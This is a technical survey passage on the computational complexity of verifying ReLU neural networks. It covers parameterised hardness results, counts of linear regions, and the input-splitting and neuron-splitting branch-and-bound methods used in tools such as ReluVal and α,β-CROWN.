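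A 2024 result by Froese and colleagues gave some reason to hope for a faster method. They studied whether a single ReLU layer is injective, meaning that it never maps two different inputs to the same output. The obvious method again goes through every cell, and there can be about n^d of them. Their search needs only about (d + 1)^d steps, each taking polynomial time. It looks for a cell where the neurons that are on do not carry enough information to recover the input. At each step it chooses one more neuron to be on, and a theorem of Helly guarantees that it never has to consider more than d + 1 candidates. Each choice adds an independent direction, so the search ends after at most d choices. With five inputs, that is roughly 7,776 steps, even if the layer has a million neurons.

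If verification had a similar algorithm, five-input networks would be easy to check because they have so few inputs, largely regardless of their width. Whether such an algorithm exists for networks with one hidden layer was an open problem until a 2026 paper by Froese and colleagues showed that it almost certainly doesn't.

### Why the power grows with the number of inputs

The hardness proofs in the previous section used one input per variable or vertex, so they do not cover networks with few inputs. The new proof encodes many more possibilities in each input. It starts from the multicoloured clique problem. Each vertex of a graph has one of k colours, and the question is whether one can choose one vertex of each colour so that every two chosen vertices share an edge.

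Froese and colleagues build a network with one input for each colour. They give every vertex a whole number, and each input's value selects a vertex of its colour. The numbers form a Sidon set, in which no two pairs have the same sum. The set 1, 2, 4, 8, 13, 21 is an example.

Suppose the red vertices have the numbers 1 and 2, the green ones 4 and 8, and the blue ones 13 and 21. The network adds up two kinds of terms:

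- For each colour, a term that equals 1 when the input is exactly one of that colour's numbers, and falls to 0 when the input is 1/8 or more away from all of them.
- For each pair of colours, a term that equals 1 when the two inputs add up to the sum for some edge, and falls to 0 when their sum is 1/4 or more away from every such number.

Three ReLUs are enough for each of these spikes, so the network has one hidden layer with 3 ReLUs per vertex and 3 per edge. If 1, 4 and 13 are all joined to each other, all six terms equal 1 at the input (1, 4, 13), and the output is 6. Without the edge between 4 and 13, the term for green and blue is 0 at that input, because no other edge has the sum 17.

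Even with fractional inputs, an output above 5 requires all six terms to be positive. Each input must then be within 1/8 of a vertex number, so the sum of any two inputs is within 1/4 of the sum of their two vertex numbers. No other pair of vertices has that sum, so the positive edge term means that these two vertices share an edge. The maximum is therefore 6 if the graph has a clique with one vertex of each colour, and at most 5 otherwise. With k colours, 6 becomes k + k(k − 1)/2, and 5 becomes one less than that.

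Trying all combinations of k vertices in a graph with V vertices takes roughly V^k steps. The best known lower bound on the time depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with v variables in time 2^o(v). Here o(v) is any function that becomes negligible compared with v as v grows. The hypothesis is unproven but widely used, and it is stronger than P ≠ NP, which would still allow a running time such as 2^√v. If it holds, no algorithm finds multicoloured cliques in time ρ(k) · V^o(k), whatever the function ρ. The network for k colours has exactly k inputs, so a similar limit applies to verification.

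If the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, then for every fixed number of hidden layers, starting from one, no complete verifier handles all queries in time ρ(d) · L^o(d). The exponent of L must therefore grow in proportion to d, even if the running time also includes an enormous factor that depends only on d. This holds even when each hidden ReLU has only a constant number of nonzero weights, all of moderate size.

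The theorem does not rule out a running time of n^(d/2), and the paper lists as open whether n^(cd) with c below 1 is possible. The theorem describes growth as d increases, so it gives no minimum time for a specific value such as d = 5. Like the NP-hardness results, it concerns the worst network of each size.

The paper shows that estimating the maximum output within any multiplicative factor is as hard as computing it exactly. The output can be shifted so that its maximum is positive in one case and at most 0 in the other, so any such estimate would be enough to distinguish the two cases.

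Depth also makes the problem harder in another sense. The classes W[1], W[2] and so on lie between the fixed-parameter tractable problems and XP, and theorists believe they are increasingly hard. Verification with h hidden layers is at least as hard as every problem in W[h] when d is the parameter. For two or more hidden layers, the proof uses the first layer to decode the inputs and the later ones to evaluate alternating "and" and "or" operations in a logical formula, with roughly one layer per alternation. Nobody has shown that verification with h hidden layers is no harder than W[h], so the exact match between layers and classes remains a conjecture.

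### One input and many layers

With few inputs and a fixed number of layers, each layer has few cells, so the whole network has few regions and the search is short. If the number of layers h can grow, this argument fails because the exponent in the bound n^(hd) on the number of regions grows with h, even with a single input (d = 1). Froese and colleagues prove that verification with a single input is NP-hard when depth is unlimited, so an algorithm that avoids counting regions could not run in polynomial time either, unless P = NP.

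Their network stores many values in one number and reads them back one digit at a time. Take the input x = 472, from which a network has to recover 4, 7 and 2. The first hidden layer compares x with the thresholds 100, 200, …, 900. For each threshold t, two neurons compute

ReLU(2(x − t + ½)) − ReLU(2(x − t)),

which is 0 up to t − ½, then rises in a straight line, and is 1 from t onwards. At x = 472, four of the nine steps have the value 1 and the other five have the value 0, so their sum is the first digit, 4. The network subtracts 400 and compares the remaining 72 with 10, 20, …, 90, which gives 7. The next layer finds the 2 in the same way. A few extra neurons carry x and the earlier digits forward.

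With one input, 50 neurons in a single layer can split the input range into at most 51 intervals. Each layer of the digit network adds only about 20 neurons but multiplies the number of cases by ten, so three layers separate 1,000 whole numbers and 30 layers separate 10^30.

The reason this leads to NP-hardness is easiest to see in base 2. A whole number between 0 and 2^v − 1 contains v bits, which v layers can recover. These layers pass the bits to the corrected 3-SAT network from the previous section, which tests every clause and rejects any value other than 0 and 1, including the fractional bits that may appear when x lies between two whole numbers. The combined network has a counterexample exactly when the formula is satisfiable. It replaces the original network's v inputs with one input and v extra layers.

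The published proof uses a larger base to get a stronger result. It starts from formulas with n variables, exactly k of which must be true, and each of k digits in base n identifies one true variable. Again assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no algorithm runs in time ρ(h) · L^o(h) with one input, so the exponent of L must also grow in proportion to the number of layers.

A network can also spread the digits over several inputs. A hundred digits can arrive in 100 inputs with no decoding layers, in ten inputs with ten layers, or in one input with 100 layers. Froese and colleagues use the balanced version to rule out running times whose exponent depends on the sum h + d instead of the product, showing that under the hypothesis no algorithm runs in time ρ(h, d) · L^o((h + d)²). Enumeration has the exponent hd, which is at most (h + d)²/4, so when depth and input dimension grow together,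 its exponent is the best possible up to a constant factor.

These one-input networks need very precise inputs. A formula with 100 variables requires a 100-bit x. The theorem allows this because it concerns exact arithmetic, in which the input can have as many digits as the problem requires. A standard 32-bit number can take only about 4 billion values, so for a real network with one such input, a computer could try them all. Five 32-bit inputs have up to 2^160 combinations, which is too many to try.

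### Four neurons per layer

The digit networks are deep, but they also have wide layers. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, show that width isn't necessary either. Verification is NP-complete for networks with four inputs and at most four neurons in every hidden layer, when the allowed inputs and the unsafe outputs are convex regions of the four-dimensional unit cube. Each layer then has only 16 conceivable patterns, so all the difficulty has to come from depth. (A neuron in the paper may apply an affine map after the ReLU as well as before it, which matters for the exact width.)

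The network simulates a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. One coordinate holds the part of the tape to the left of the machine's position, and another holds the machine's state together with the rest of the tape. The remaining two hold intermediate results and an error flag.

Storing a tape in one number takes some care. In binary, 0.0111… and 0.1 are the same number, so two different tapes could coincide. The first bit would also jump from 0 to 1 at that point, and a ReLU network can't compute a jump because its output is always continuous. Bournez and colleagues therefore write the tape in base 4 and use only the digits 1 (for a 0) and 3 (for a 1), an idea that goes back to Siegelmann and Sontag in 1991. The tape 1, 0, 1 becomes

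3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 0.859375.

A number that starts with the digit 1 lies between 1/4 and 1/2, and one that starts with 3 lies between 3/4 and 1. ReLUs can compute the first digit exactly, using a ramp that rises in the gap between these ranges. Multiplying by 4 and subtracting the digit then moves the tape along by one place. In the example, this gives 3.4375 − 3 = 0.4375, which encodes the remaining tape 0, 1.

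However, a verification query allows a box of inputs, and nearly all of its points contain the forbidden digits 0 and 2. The network can detect these inputs but cannot first convert them into valid tapes. Gaps of invalid numbers separate the valid codes, so any continuous function from the box into the set of valid codes is constant. Before each simulated step, a few ReLUs compute a function that is 0 when the leading digit is 1 or 3 and positive inside the gaps. The fourth coordinate stores the largest value so far, so it stays positive once an input fails the test. The query counts an output as a violation only if this coordinate is still 0.

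A companion paper, *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026), reaches the same conclusion by reduction from 3-SAT. It proves that verification is NP-complete at width 3 when the inputs come from a discrete set of valid codes, and at width 4 for all inputs between 0 and 1. Bournez and colleagues note that verification takes polynomial time at width 1. Width 2 is open, but the companion paper conjectures that it is NP-hard.

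The same construction has consequences for networks that run in a loop, such as a controller that repeatedly acts on its own last result. Bournez and colleagues show that it is undecidable whether repeated passes through one fixed width-4 network can ever reach an unsafe region, meaning that no algorithm answers correctly in every case. If the number of passes is capped, and the cap is small enough to write in unary (one stroke per pass), the problem is NP-complete again. A complete verifier always exists for a single pass, so proving a property of one pass is much easier than proving it for the whole loop.

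They conclude that depth, not width, drives the worst-case cost. This seems right for the networks they construct, where width stays at four. Width can still matter in general, because verification is NP-hard even with one hidden layer if the width and the number of inputs can grow. They also caution that their analysis does not explain how solvers behave on trained networks.

### The bounds for a network the size of ACAS Xu

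The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. The general bound n^(hd) is 50^30, or about 10^51, far below the 2^300 (about 2 × 10^90) conceivable patterns. The small number of inputs therefore rules out almost all patterns, but the bound still allows far too many to enumerate. The exact cell count gives a better bound of 2,369,936^6, or about 2 × 10^38. At a billion linear programs per second, checking that many regions would take more than 10^21 years.

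Yet Katz and colleagues proved properties of these networks in 2017, so the worst-case bounds can't explain why verification succeeded. The number of cases does grow polynomially at fixed depth and input dimension, but for these networks the polynomial is much too large to be useful.

Part of the explanation may be that ordinary networks have far fewer regions than the bounds allow. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, studied the average number of regions when the weights and biases are random. They found that it is roughly at most

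N^d/d!,

where N is the total number of neurons. With 300 neurons and five inputs, this is about 2 × 10^10.

This formula does not depend on depth. A single layer of 300 neurons with five inputs can have up to R(300, 5) regions, which is also about 2 × 10^10. So a typical deep network has a similar number of regions to a shallow one with the same number of neurons. The maximum number of regions grows exponentially with depth, but reaching it requires carefully chosen weights.

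The theorem assumes that the weights and biases come from a continuous distribution, that the biases aren't packed too tightly around particular values, and that the values inside the network don't respond too steeply to the input on average. The bound is per unit of input volume and holds on cubes that are not too small. It also contains a constant T that depends on the distribution, so the full expression is (TN)^d/d!. For five inputs, a T of 10 would multiply the estimate of 2 × 10^10 by 100,000, so that estimate is only a rough guide.

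The digit networks are consistent with this bound. If their input is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the slopes of the steps that read the last digits must grow exponentially with the number of digits. T would have to be just as large, so the bound would allow all the regions these networks have.

The estimate is less certain for trained networks, whose weights are not random draws. Hanin and Rolnick argue that their theorem "strongly suggests" similar counts throughout training. In their experiments, the number of regions stayed far below the theoretical maximum even on tasks where more regions would have been an advantage. This is reasonable evidence that training does not usually produce anything like a digit network, but it does not guarantee this for any particular network, and a verifier has to be correct on the network it is given.

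Checking even 2 × 10^10 regions individually would take almost eight months at 1,000 linear programs per second. The formula does not help for networks with hundreds of inputs, because the theorem's limit is 2^N when d is at least N.

The number of regions is also only loosely related to the number of subproblems in a branch-and-bound search. Good bounds can prove a property on many regions at once. For the two-ReLU network, a single calculation with the linear relaxation covered both regions. But a search that splits the input box can need more parts than the network has regions, because the splits don't follow the borders between regions. With interval bounds, it took four squares to prove that the same network's output stays below 1.2.

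## Splitting the input space

Input splitting cuts the input box into smaller boxes until the verifier can decide whether the property holds on each one. Its running time depends on how small the boxes must be and how many coordinates the verifier must cut to make them that small.

### The search loop in ReluVal

ReluVal, an early verifier of this kind, comes from Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*. It starts with the whole input region as one box and does the same with every box:

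1. It computes bounds on the output over the box.
2. If the bounds satisfy the property, it discards the box.
3. Otherwise it runs the network at the midpoint of the box. If the output violates the property, it returns that input as a counterexample and stops.
4. If the midpoint causes no violation, it chooses a coordinate, halves the box along it, and puts both halves back on the list.

ReluVal stops with a proof when the list is empty, and reports a timeout after a preset number of rounds.

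For the first step, ReluVal uses symbolic intervals. It keeps two affine expressions in the inputs for each neuron, a lower and an upper bound on the neuron's value. If the neuron is on over the whole box, ReluVal leaves both expressions unchanged, and if it is off, ReluVal sets both to 0. If the neuron is unstable, ReluVal replaces the lower expression with 0 and, if the upper expression can be negative, replaces it with its largest value over the box.

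Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a network whose inputs are x in [4, 6] and y in [1, 5]. Two hidden neurons receive 2x + 3y and x + y, the output is the first minus the second, and the goal is to prove that the output is at most 20. Plain intervals give [11, 27] and [5, 11] for the neurons, so the output range is [0, 22] and the proof fails. Because both neurons are always on, the output can be written symbolically as x + 2y, which lies in [6, 16] and so proves the property.

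ReluVal rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the bounds stay valid in floating-point arithmetic. In tests, Wang and colleagues found that some counterexamples Reluplex reported came from rounding errors.

### Choosing the coordinate

The simplest rule is to cut the widest coordinate. This can waste cuts on an input that barely affects the output, and the choice depends on the units of each input. ReluVal instead multiplies each coordinate's width by an upper bound on the output's gradient in that coordinate, and cuts the coordinate with the largest product. To bound the gradient, it passes intervals backwards through the network, using a slope of 1 for a neuron that is on, 0 for one that is off, and the interval [0, 1] for an unstable one.

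In the example, the gradient is 1 in x and 2 in y, and the widths are 2 and 4, so the products of gradient and width are 2 and 8. Cutting y in half lowers the plain interval bound from 22 to 20, which proves the property, while cutting x in half lowers it only to 21.

A verifier can also estimate the gain directly, by computing bounds on both halves for every possible cut and keeping the best one. Each choice takes two bound computations per input, which is ten for five inputs and 1,568 for 784. Scores that take less computation, like ReluVal's, therefore become more attractive as the number of inputs grows.

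If the gradient bounds show that the output only rises, or only falls, as one input increases across the box, the output's extremes occur at the ends of that input's range. ReluVal then checks those two end values and never splits that input's range, so the subproblem has one fewer free dimension.

Wang and colleagues measured the effect of each technique. Symbolic intervals reduced the average depth of the search tree by up to 49 percent and the running time by 99.99 percent. Halving the depth can save this much time because a full binary tree of depth D ends in 2^D boxes, and a tree half as deep ends in only the square root of that number. Choosing coordinates by gradient and width instead of cutting them in a fixed order reduced the average depth by 11 percent and the running time by up to 96 percent. The check for rising or falling outputs reduced the running time by about 17 percent.

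### How the number of boxes grows

Suppose that, on a box of width w, the computed bound differs from the true extreme by at most Cw for some constant C. Suppose also that the true output always stays at least m away from the limit. The verifier can then settle every box narrower than m/C. If m/C is 1/20 of each input's range, a uniform grid needs 20 pieces per coordinate and 20^d boxes in total:

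| Free inputs (d) | Boxes in the grid |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20 |
| 2 | 400 |
| 5 | 3.2 million |
| 10 | about 10^13 |
| 784 | about 10^1020 |

Halving the required box width multiplies the number of boxes by 2^d for d inputs, which is a factor of 32 for five inputs and about 10^236 for 784. The boxes are independent, so a thousand processors can check them in parallel. With 20 pieces per coordinate, however, a thousandfold speed-up allows only two more inputs in the same running time.

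Wang and colleagues prove that the error shrinks in proportion to the width of the pieces. Dividing each coordinate into N pieces leaves an error of at most 2Lw/N, where w is the width of the original box and L is a constant of the network's interval computation. They describe this as splitting the input into N pieces, and their formula combines only the N boxes along the diagonal of the grid. With two inputs and N = 3, those boxes cover three of the nine squares. A valid bound for d inputs needs all N^d boxes, so the error shrinks much more slowly as the number of boxes grows than their formula suggests.

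A fine grid is practical when only a few inputs vary. In one test on an ACAS Xu network, Wang and colleagues fixed the two angles and two speeds and let only the distance to the other aircraft vary. They used ReluVal to split the range of distances into 262,144 intervals and found that all the violations lay in the upper part of the range. Splitting all five inputs this finely would produce about 10^27 boxes.

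### What adaptive splitting saves

ReluVal keeps large boxes where the output is far from the limit and makes small ones only where needed. How much this saves over a uniform grid depends on the shape of the region where the output is close to the limit.

Suppose the output comes close to the limit only at one corner of the box. The verifier halves every coordinate, settles all the resulting boxes except the one at that corner, and repeats this on the remaining box. After five rounds, the smallest box is 1/32 as wide as the original. With five inputs, the search produces 156 boxes, compared with 34 million in a uniform grid of that width. With ten inputs, it produces 5,116, compared with about 10^15. But with 784 inputs, a single round makes about 10^236 boxes, so the search would have to cut only a few coordinates.

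The savings are smaller if the output is close to the limit along a whole surface, which can happen when the input region runs along a decision boundary. The verifier then needs roughly 20^(d−1) small boxes to cover the surface in the example above. If the output is nearly constant and just inside the limit, every box has to be small and the adaptive search becomes a uniform grid.

ReluVal has nevertheless proved properties with 784 free inputs. Wang and colleagues ran it on a handwritten-digit classifier with two hidden layers of 512 neurons and allowed every pixel to change. It proved 956 of 1,000 test images safe for changes of up to 1 unit per pixel, and 721 for changes of up to 2. Halving all 784 coordinates once would create 2^784 regions, far too many to search, so the bounds must have been nearly tight enough before any splitting.

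### Many separate pairs

The two-ReLU network for |x1 − x2| extends to any number of inputs. Take k separate pairs, so d = 2k, and let the output be

|x1 − x2| + |x3 − x4| + … + |x(2k−1) − x(2k)|,

with every input between 0 and 1. The true maximum is k, and the property to prove is that the output is at most k + 0.5.

With interval bounds, any division of the cube that proves this property has at least 2^k boxes. The cube has 2^k corners where every pair is either (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the output at each is k. If one box contains two of these corners, some pair is (1, 0) at one and (0, 1) at the other. Both inputs of that pair then range from 0 to 1 over the box, so the interval bound for the pair is 2. Every other pair has a difference of 1 somewhere in the box, so its bound is at least 1. The total is at least 2 + (k − 1) = k + 1, which is too high to prove the property. Each box in a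 successful division therefore contains at most one of these corners, so there must be at least as many boxes as corners.

Halving every input gives 4^k boxes with a bound of exactly k on each, so the smallest sufficient number of boxes is between 2^k and 4^k. For 784 inputs, even the lower limit is about 10^118. ReluVal's symbolic intervals don't avoid this growth. When a pair of inputs has its full range, both of its neurons are unstable, and ReluVal replaces both upper expressions with the constant 1, which again gives a bound of 2.

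The linear relaxation bounds each pair by 1, as before, so it proves the same property without any split. This takes one bound computation, whether there are two inputs or 784.

The query itself is easy, so the exponential growth comes from combining input splitting with interval bounds. A tighter relaxation can still lead to exponential growth on a different network. Take k separate copies of the triangle network, each with three inputs, and the property that the sum of their outputs is at most 2k + 0.5. Each triangle has a true maximum of 2, but the linear relaxation gives 3 when all three inputs have their full range. There are 2^k corners where every triangle's input is either (1, 0, 0) or (0, 1, 1). Any box containing two of them has a bound of at least 2k + 1, which is too high to prove the property, so input splitting with the linear relaxation again needs a separate box for each corner.

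A verifier that detects the separation can handle both networks easily by checking one pair or one triangle at a time, so its work grows in proportion to k. A plain search over boxes multiplies the cases instead, because each cut applies to a single box and the verifier must repeat it in all the others.

### When splitting ends

Input splitting ends if the property holds with a positive margin m, because the verifier can prove the property on every box narrower than m/C. It also ends if some input strictly violates the property. Because the network is continuous, all sufficiently close inputs violate it too, so as the boxes around that input shrink, one of their midpoints will eventually violate the property. Both arguments assume that the search keeps cutting every coordinate that still loosens the bound.

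The search may never end if the margin is exactly zero. Take one input x between 0 and 1, let z = x − 1/3, and let the output be

y = ReLU(2z) + ReLU(−2z) − ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z).

This equals 2|z| − |z| = |z|, so the property y ≥ 0 holds, with y = 0 at x = 1/3. On any interval with 1/3 strictly inside, the linear relaxation allows the first two terms to be 0 at z = 0 while the last two ReLUs are positive, so its lower bound is negative. Repeated halving cuts only at fractions like 1/4, 3/8 and 11/32, never at 1/3, so one interval always contains 1/3 in its interior. The lower bound on that interval gets closer to 0 but stays negative, and no midpoint gives a counterexample.

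Completeness then requires an exact step. Here, the verifier could cut at x = 1/3, where the neurons switch, because the network is affine on each side. In general, it can stop cutting once a box is small and solve a linear program for each activation pattern still possible there. Small boxes usually have few unstable neurons, and so few patterns to check. An engineer who doesn't need the exact limit can instead verify y ≥ −0.001, which has a positive margin.

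Wang and colleagues prove convergence for any desired accuracy above zero, but their proof does not cover a margin of zero. On a query like this one, a search that only halves boxes would run until it reached its round limit or the limit of its arithmetic precision.

### What the size of the network adds

The amount of computation needed for input splitting depends partly on the size of the network, even though the box count, 20^d, depends only on how many inputs vary.

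Every box needs at least one bound computation, which takes longer for larger networks. Computing plain intervals takes about as long as running the network once or twice, so doubling the width of a fully connected network roughly quadruples the time per box. Symbolic intervals take longer because every expression has a coefficient for each input. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) reports that recomputing all the linear bounds can take 10 seconds per box for a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons. At that speed, processing 3.2 million boxes one after another would take about a year.

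This part of the cost grows only polynomially. Depth can raise the cost more, because it increases C. In an interval computation, the width of a neuron's input range is the sum of the widths of the previous layer's ranges, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. If the absolute weights into each neuron add up to 2, each layer can double the width. One extra layer may then halve the box width that the verifier needs, which multiplies the number of boxes in a uniform grid by 32 with five inputs and by 2^784 with 784. The true output may be much less sensitive, because positive and negative weights partly cancel, but intervals ignore the cancellation.

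The same issue arises in a search that treats the network as a black box. Suppose we know a constant K such that changing every input by at most r changes the output by at most Kr. The smallest such K is the network's Lipschitz constant. The verifier can then bound the output over a box of half-width r by running the network at the centre and adding and subtracting Kr. If these bounds don't prove the property, the verifier splits the box as before. For fixed K and margin, the number of boxes does not depend directly on the number of neurons.

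The true Lipschitz constant of the k-pair network is 2k. At the centre of the cube the output is 0 and r is ½, so using K = 2k gives an upper bound of 2k × ½ = k, and one evaluation proves the property. But a verifier must first find a valid K, and the easy way is to multiply one bound per layer. The absolute weights into each hidden neuron add up to 2, and those into the output add up to 2k, so this method gives K = 4k. The upper bound is then 2k, the same as with intervals.

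Even the exact constant can be huge in a deep network. A 30-layer version of the digit network above has slopes of around 10^30 on an input between 0 and 1, so a fine enough grid would need about 10^30 intervals even though only one input varies. The number of free inputs therefore determines the cost only when the network's sensitivity and the looseness of the bounds stay about the same.

### Clipping boxes with linear bounds

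When the bounds on a box fail to prove the property, Zhou and colleagues use the linear bound to narrow the remaining search, whereas an ordinary search uses only the fact that the bounds failed. Linear bound propagation produces an affine function a·x + c that is at most the output f(x) everywhere in the box. If the property is f(x) > 0, it holds wherever a·x + c > 0, so only the part of the box where a·x + c ≤ 0 needs further work.

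Their faster method, relaxed clipping, replaces the box with the smallest box that contains this remaining part. For example, if the box is the unit square and the lower bound is x1 + x2 − 0.5, the remaining part is where x1 + x2 ≤ 0.5. There, x1 is largest when x2 is 0, so its new upper limit is 0.5, and the same holds for x2. This removes three quarters of the square without another pass through the network. A single formula gives each new limit, and for one constraint the total computation is proportional to the number of inputs.

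Relaxed clipping sometimes removes nothing. If the remaining part is x1 + x2 ≤ 1, half the square is settled, but x1 can still be 1 when x2 is 0, and vice versa, so the smallest box around the remaining part is the whole square. The same happens in higher dimensions whenever the dividing plane passes through the middle of the cube at the same angle to every axis.

Complete clipping keeps the slanted constraint and uses it to tighten the bounds of unstable neurons. For each neuron, the verifier minimizes or maximizes an affine function over the box, subject to the constraint. With one constraint, this is a version of the fractional knapsack problem, which the verifier can solve exactly by sorting the coordinates by a ratio. With several constraints, it handles them one at a time, which gives valid but possibly looser bounds. On one ACAS Xu query, this took 0.0028 seconds on average, compared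 with 2.5 seconds for the commercial solver Gurobi, and the average error was below 0.001.

Zhou and colleagues built both methods into α,β-CROWN and compared them with the original on three benchmarks that suit input splitting. The lsnc benchmark concerns the stability of neural controllers, and nn4sys networks used in computer systems. In the table, relaxed clipping cuts each box and then clips both halves, which worked better than clipping before the cut.

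| Benchmark | Method | Subproblems | Total time (s) | Queries verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | No clipping | 142,293,985 | 115 | 40 |
| lsnc | Relaxed | 66,412,652 | 98 | 40 |
| lsnc | Complete | 5,334,421 | 84 | 40 |
| ACAS Xu | No clipping | 7,154,387 | 281 | 138 |
| ACAS Xu | Relaxed | 2,557,715 | 150 | 139 |
| ACAS Xu | Complete | 1,533,068 | 169 | 139 |
| nn4sys | No clipping | 4,440,252 | 1,581 | 194 |
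| nn4sys | Relaxed | 2,300,894 | 1,166 | 194 |
| nn4sys | Complete | 2,141,288 | 2,846 | 194 |

Complete clipping reduces the number of subproblems without a matching reduction in total time. On lsnc, it removes 96 percent of the subproblems but cuts the time by only 27 percent, because each remaining subproblem takes about 20 times as long. On nn4sys, it halves the number of subproblems but increases the total time by 80 percent.

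On ACAS Xu, the benefit of clipping comes almost entirely from two queries. One accounts for about 5.5 million of the original 7.2 million subproblems, and complete clipping reduces that number to 112,431. The other exceeds the time limit without clipping and takes about 7 seconds with complete clipping. On the easier queries, all the methods average about one second.

Zhou and colleagues also tried harder control problems, with a time limit of three days. One involves a simplified quadrotor drone with a six-coordinate state. The verifier has to prove a stability condition for the states in a large box where a function of the state, called a Lyapunov function, lies between 0.2 and 0.20001, so the proof covers only a thin shell of the box. α,β-CROWN didn't finish without clipping. Relaxed clipping took 58 hours and 2.6 billion subproblems, and complete clipping took 22 hours and 1.1 billion.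 A uniform grid of 1.1 billion boxes would divide each coordinate into only about 32 pieces. On a variant with a larger region, only complete clipping finished, after 29 hours.

These problems have only one more input than ACAS Xu, so tool developers have good reason not to rely on input splitting alone. PyRAT splits inputs on smaller networks and problems but neurons on larger ReLU networks, and CORA splits both at the same time, according to their developers' descriptions, reproduced in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

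## Splitting on neurons

Neuron splitting divides the problem by whether a ReLU is active or inactive, without dividing the input box. The number of subproblems therefore depends mainly on how many ReLUs are unstable, and only indirectly on how many inputs vary.

### The search loop

A verifier that splits on neurons uses the branch-and-bound loop described earlier. For each subproblem, it computes bounds on every neuron and on the output. If these don't prove the property and it finds no counterexample, it continues as follows:

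1. It lists the neurons that are still unstable and chooses one.
2. It creates two branches. In one, the neuron is on, so z ≥ 0 and the ReLU returns z. In the other, the neuron is off, so z ≤ 0 and the ReLU returns 0.
3. It tightens the bounds in each branch with the new constraint and puts both branches back on the list.

The gain comes from the second step. *PREMAP* (2024) explains that an exact linear function replaces the chosen neuron's relaxation in each branch, so that neuron no longer contributes error. Under the new constraint, other neurons may also turn out to be stable within the branch, and *Learning to Split* (2025) notes that the verifier never has to branch on those.

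Suppose u neurons are unstable at the start. If the verifier always keeps the tighter of its old and new bounds, a neuron that becomes stable stays stable. Each path through the tree then contains at most u splits, so the tree has at most 2^u leaves. After u splits the activation pattern is complete, and a linear program gives the exact answer. The search therefore ends, even on the one-input function |x − 1/3| from the previous section, where halving the interval never ended.

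This guarantee requires a piecewise-linear activation function. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) points out that splitting a smooth activation such as tanh or sigmoid can tighten the bounds but doesn't give a complete verifier, because each piece is still curved. Input splitting works with any activation function.

Some solvers delay splitting as long as possible. Reluplex keeps a trial value for every neuron and repairs the values that violate a constraint. In Albarghouthi's account, it splits a ReLU only after trying to repair it more than a set number of times.

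### Six leaves for the triangle

The triangle network from the maximum-cut reduction computes |x1 − x2| + |x2 − x3| + |x3 − x1| with six ReLUs, all unstable on the unit cube. The property to prove is again that the output is at most 2.5, but the linear relaxation alone only gives an upper bound of 3.

The verifier first splits on ReLU(x1 − x2). In the branch where it is on, x1 ≥ x2, and the recomputed bounds show that its partner ReLU(x2 − x1) is off. One split has settled two neurons, but x1 − x2 can still be 1 and the relaxation still allows 1 for each of the other edges, so the bound remains 3. The verifier then splits on ReLU(x2 − x3):

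- If x2 ≥ x3, then x1 ≥ x2 ≥ x3, which also settles the sign of x3 − x1. The output is 2(x1 − x3), which is at most 2.
- If x2 ≤ x3, then x2 is the smallest input, but either x1 or x3 may be the largest. At x1 = x3 = 1 and x2 = 0 the relaxation allows the third edge to contribute 1, although its true contribution is 0, so the bound is 3 again. Splitting on ReLU(x3 − x1) leaves 2(x3 − x2) in one branch and 2(x1 − x2) in the other, and both are at most 2.

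This half has three leaves, and the half with x1 ≤ x2 is symmetric. The whole proof therefore takes five splits and has six leaves, one for each ordering of the inputs.

Recomputing the bounds can reduce the number of splits. If the verifier kept the original range of [−1, 1] for each partner neuron, the bound on every leaf would be 2.5 instead of 2. This is just enough to prove the property above, but a limit of 2.2 would need further splits. Bunel and colleagues measured the effect on ACAS Xu with two methods that use the same relaxation and splitting rule. One rebuilt all its bounds in every subproblem, which took 1.69 seconds per subproblem, while Planet, an earlier solver that doesn't do this, took only 0.0015. The slower method still solved far more queries.

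### How the number of inputs limits the tree

Every complete activation pattern that some input in the box produces corresponds to a linear region that meets the box. A verifier that discards impossible branches therefore has no more full-pattern leaves than there are such regions. (The two branches of a split overlap where z = 0. The verifier can ignore a pattern that occurs only on such a boundary, since the network is continuous and a neighbouring region covers the same inputs.)

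The same argument limits the dead ends. Suppose the verifier fixes the neurons layer by layer and uses a linear program at each step to check whether any inputs remain. Every subproblem it splits then contains at least one region, and each region lies in at most u of these subproblems, so with R regions the search makes at most R × u splits. For 50 unstable neurons in one hidden layer and two inputs, R is at most 1,276 and the search makes at most 63,800 splits, compared with 2^50 (about 10^15) conceivable patterns. With 50 or more inputs, all 2^50 patterns may occur and the limit no longer helps.

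In deeper networks, verifiers usually choose neurons from any layer. A constraint on a later neuron is not linear in the inputs while earlier neurons are still unstable, so the verifier checks a relaxed version of it. As a result, it may split an impossible branch several more times before detecting the contradiction. Bounds on the number of regions also grow quickly with depth, so a small d limits the size of the tree much less in a deep network.

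Neuron splitting, like input splitting, can require exponentially many leaves. One example is a network of k separate triangles, with the property that their outputs add up to at most 2k + 0.5. If the ordering in any triangle is still open, that triangle has a bound of 3 and the others have bounds of at least 2, so the total is at least 2k + 1 and the proof fails. Every leaf must therefore fix the ordering in every triangle, which takes 6^k leaves. Ten triangles have 30 inputs and 60 ReLUs, and need about 60 million leaves. This is far fewer than 2^60, but each additional triangle multiplies the number by six.

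### What makes a neuron unstable

Let z be the value a first-layer neuron receives at the centre of the box, r the half-width of the box, and S the sum of the absolute values of the neuron's weights on the free inputs. Over the box, the neuron's input ranges from z − rS to z + rS, so the neuron is unstable when |z| < rS.

For example, a neuron with 784 inputs, weights of 0.1 or −0.1, and z = 2 is always on at r = 0.01, where rS is 0.784. At r = 0.05, rS is 3.92, which exceeds z, so the neuron is unstable. If only five inputs vary at r = 0.05, rS is 0.025 and the neuron is stable again. Wider boxes and more free inputs therefore increase u, even though the network has not changed.

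Depth adds to this because the ranges that reach later layers are already too wide. A neuron deep in the network may be on for every input while its computed bounds still cross zero. One of its two branches is then empty, but the verifier needs some work to establish that. Better bounds reduce u in such cases, and training can also reduce it.

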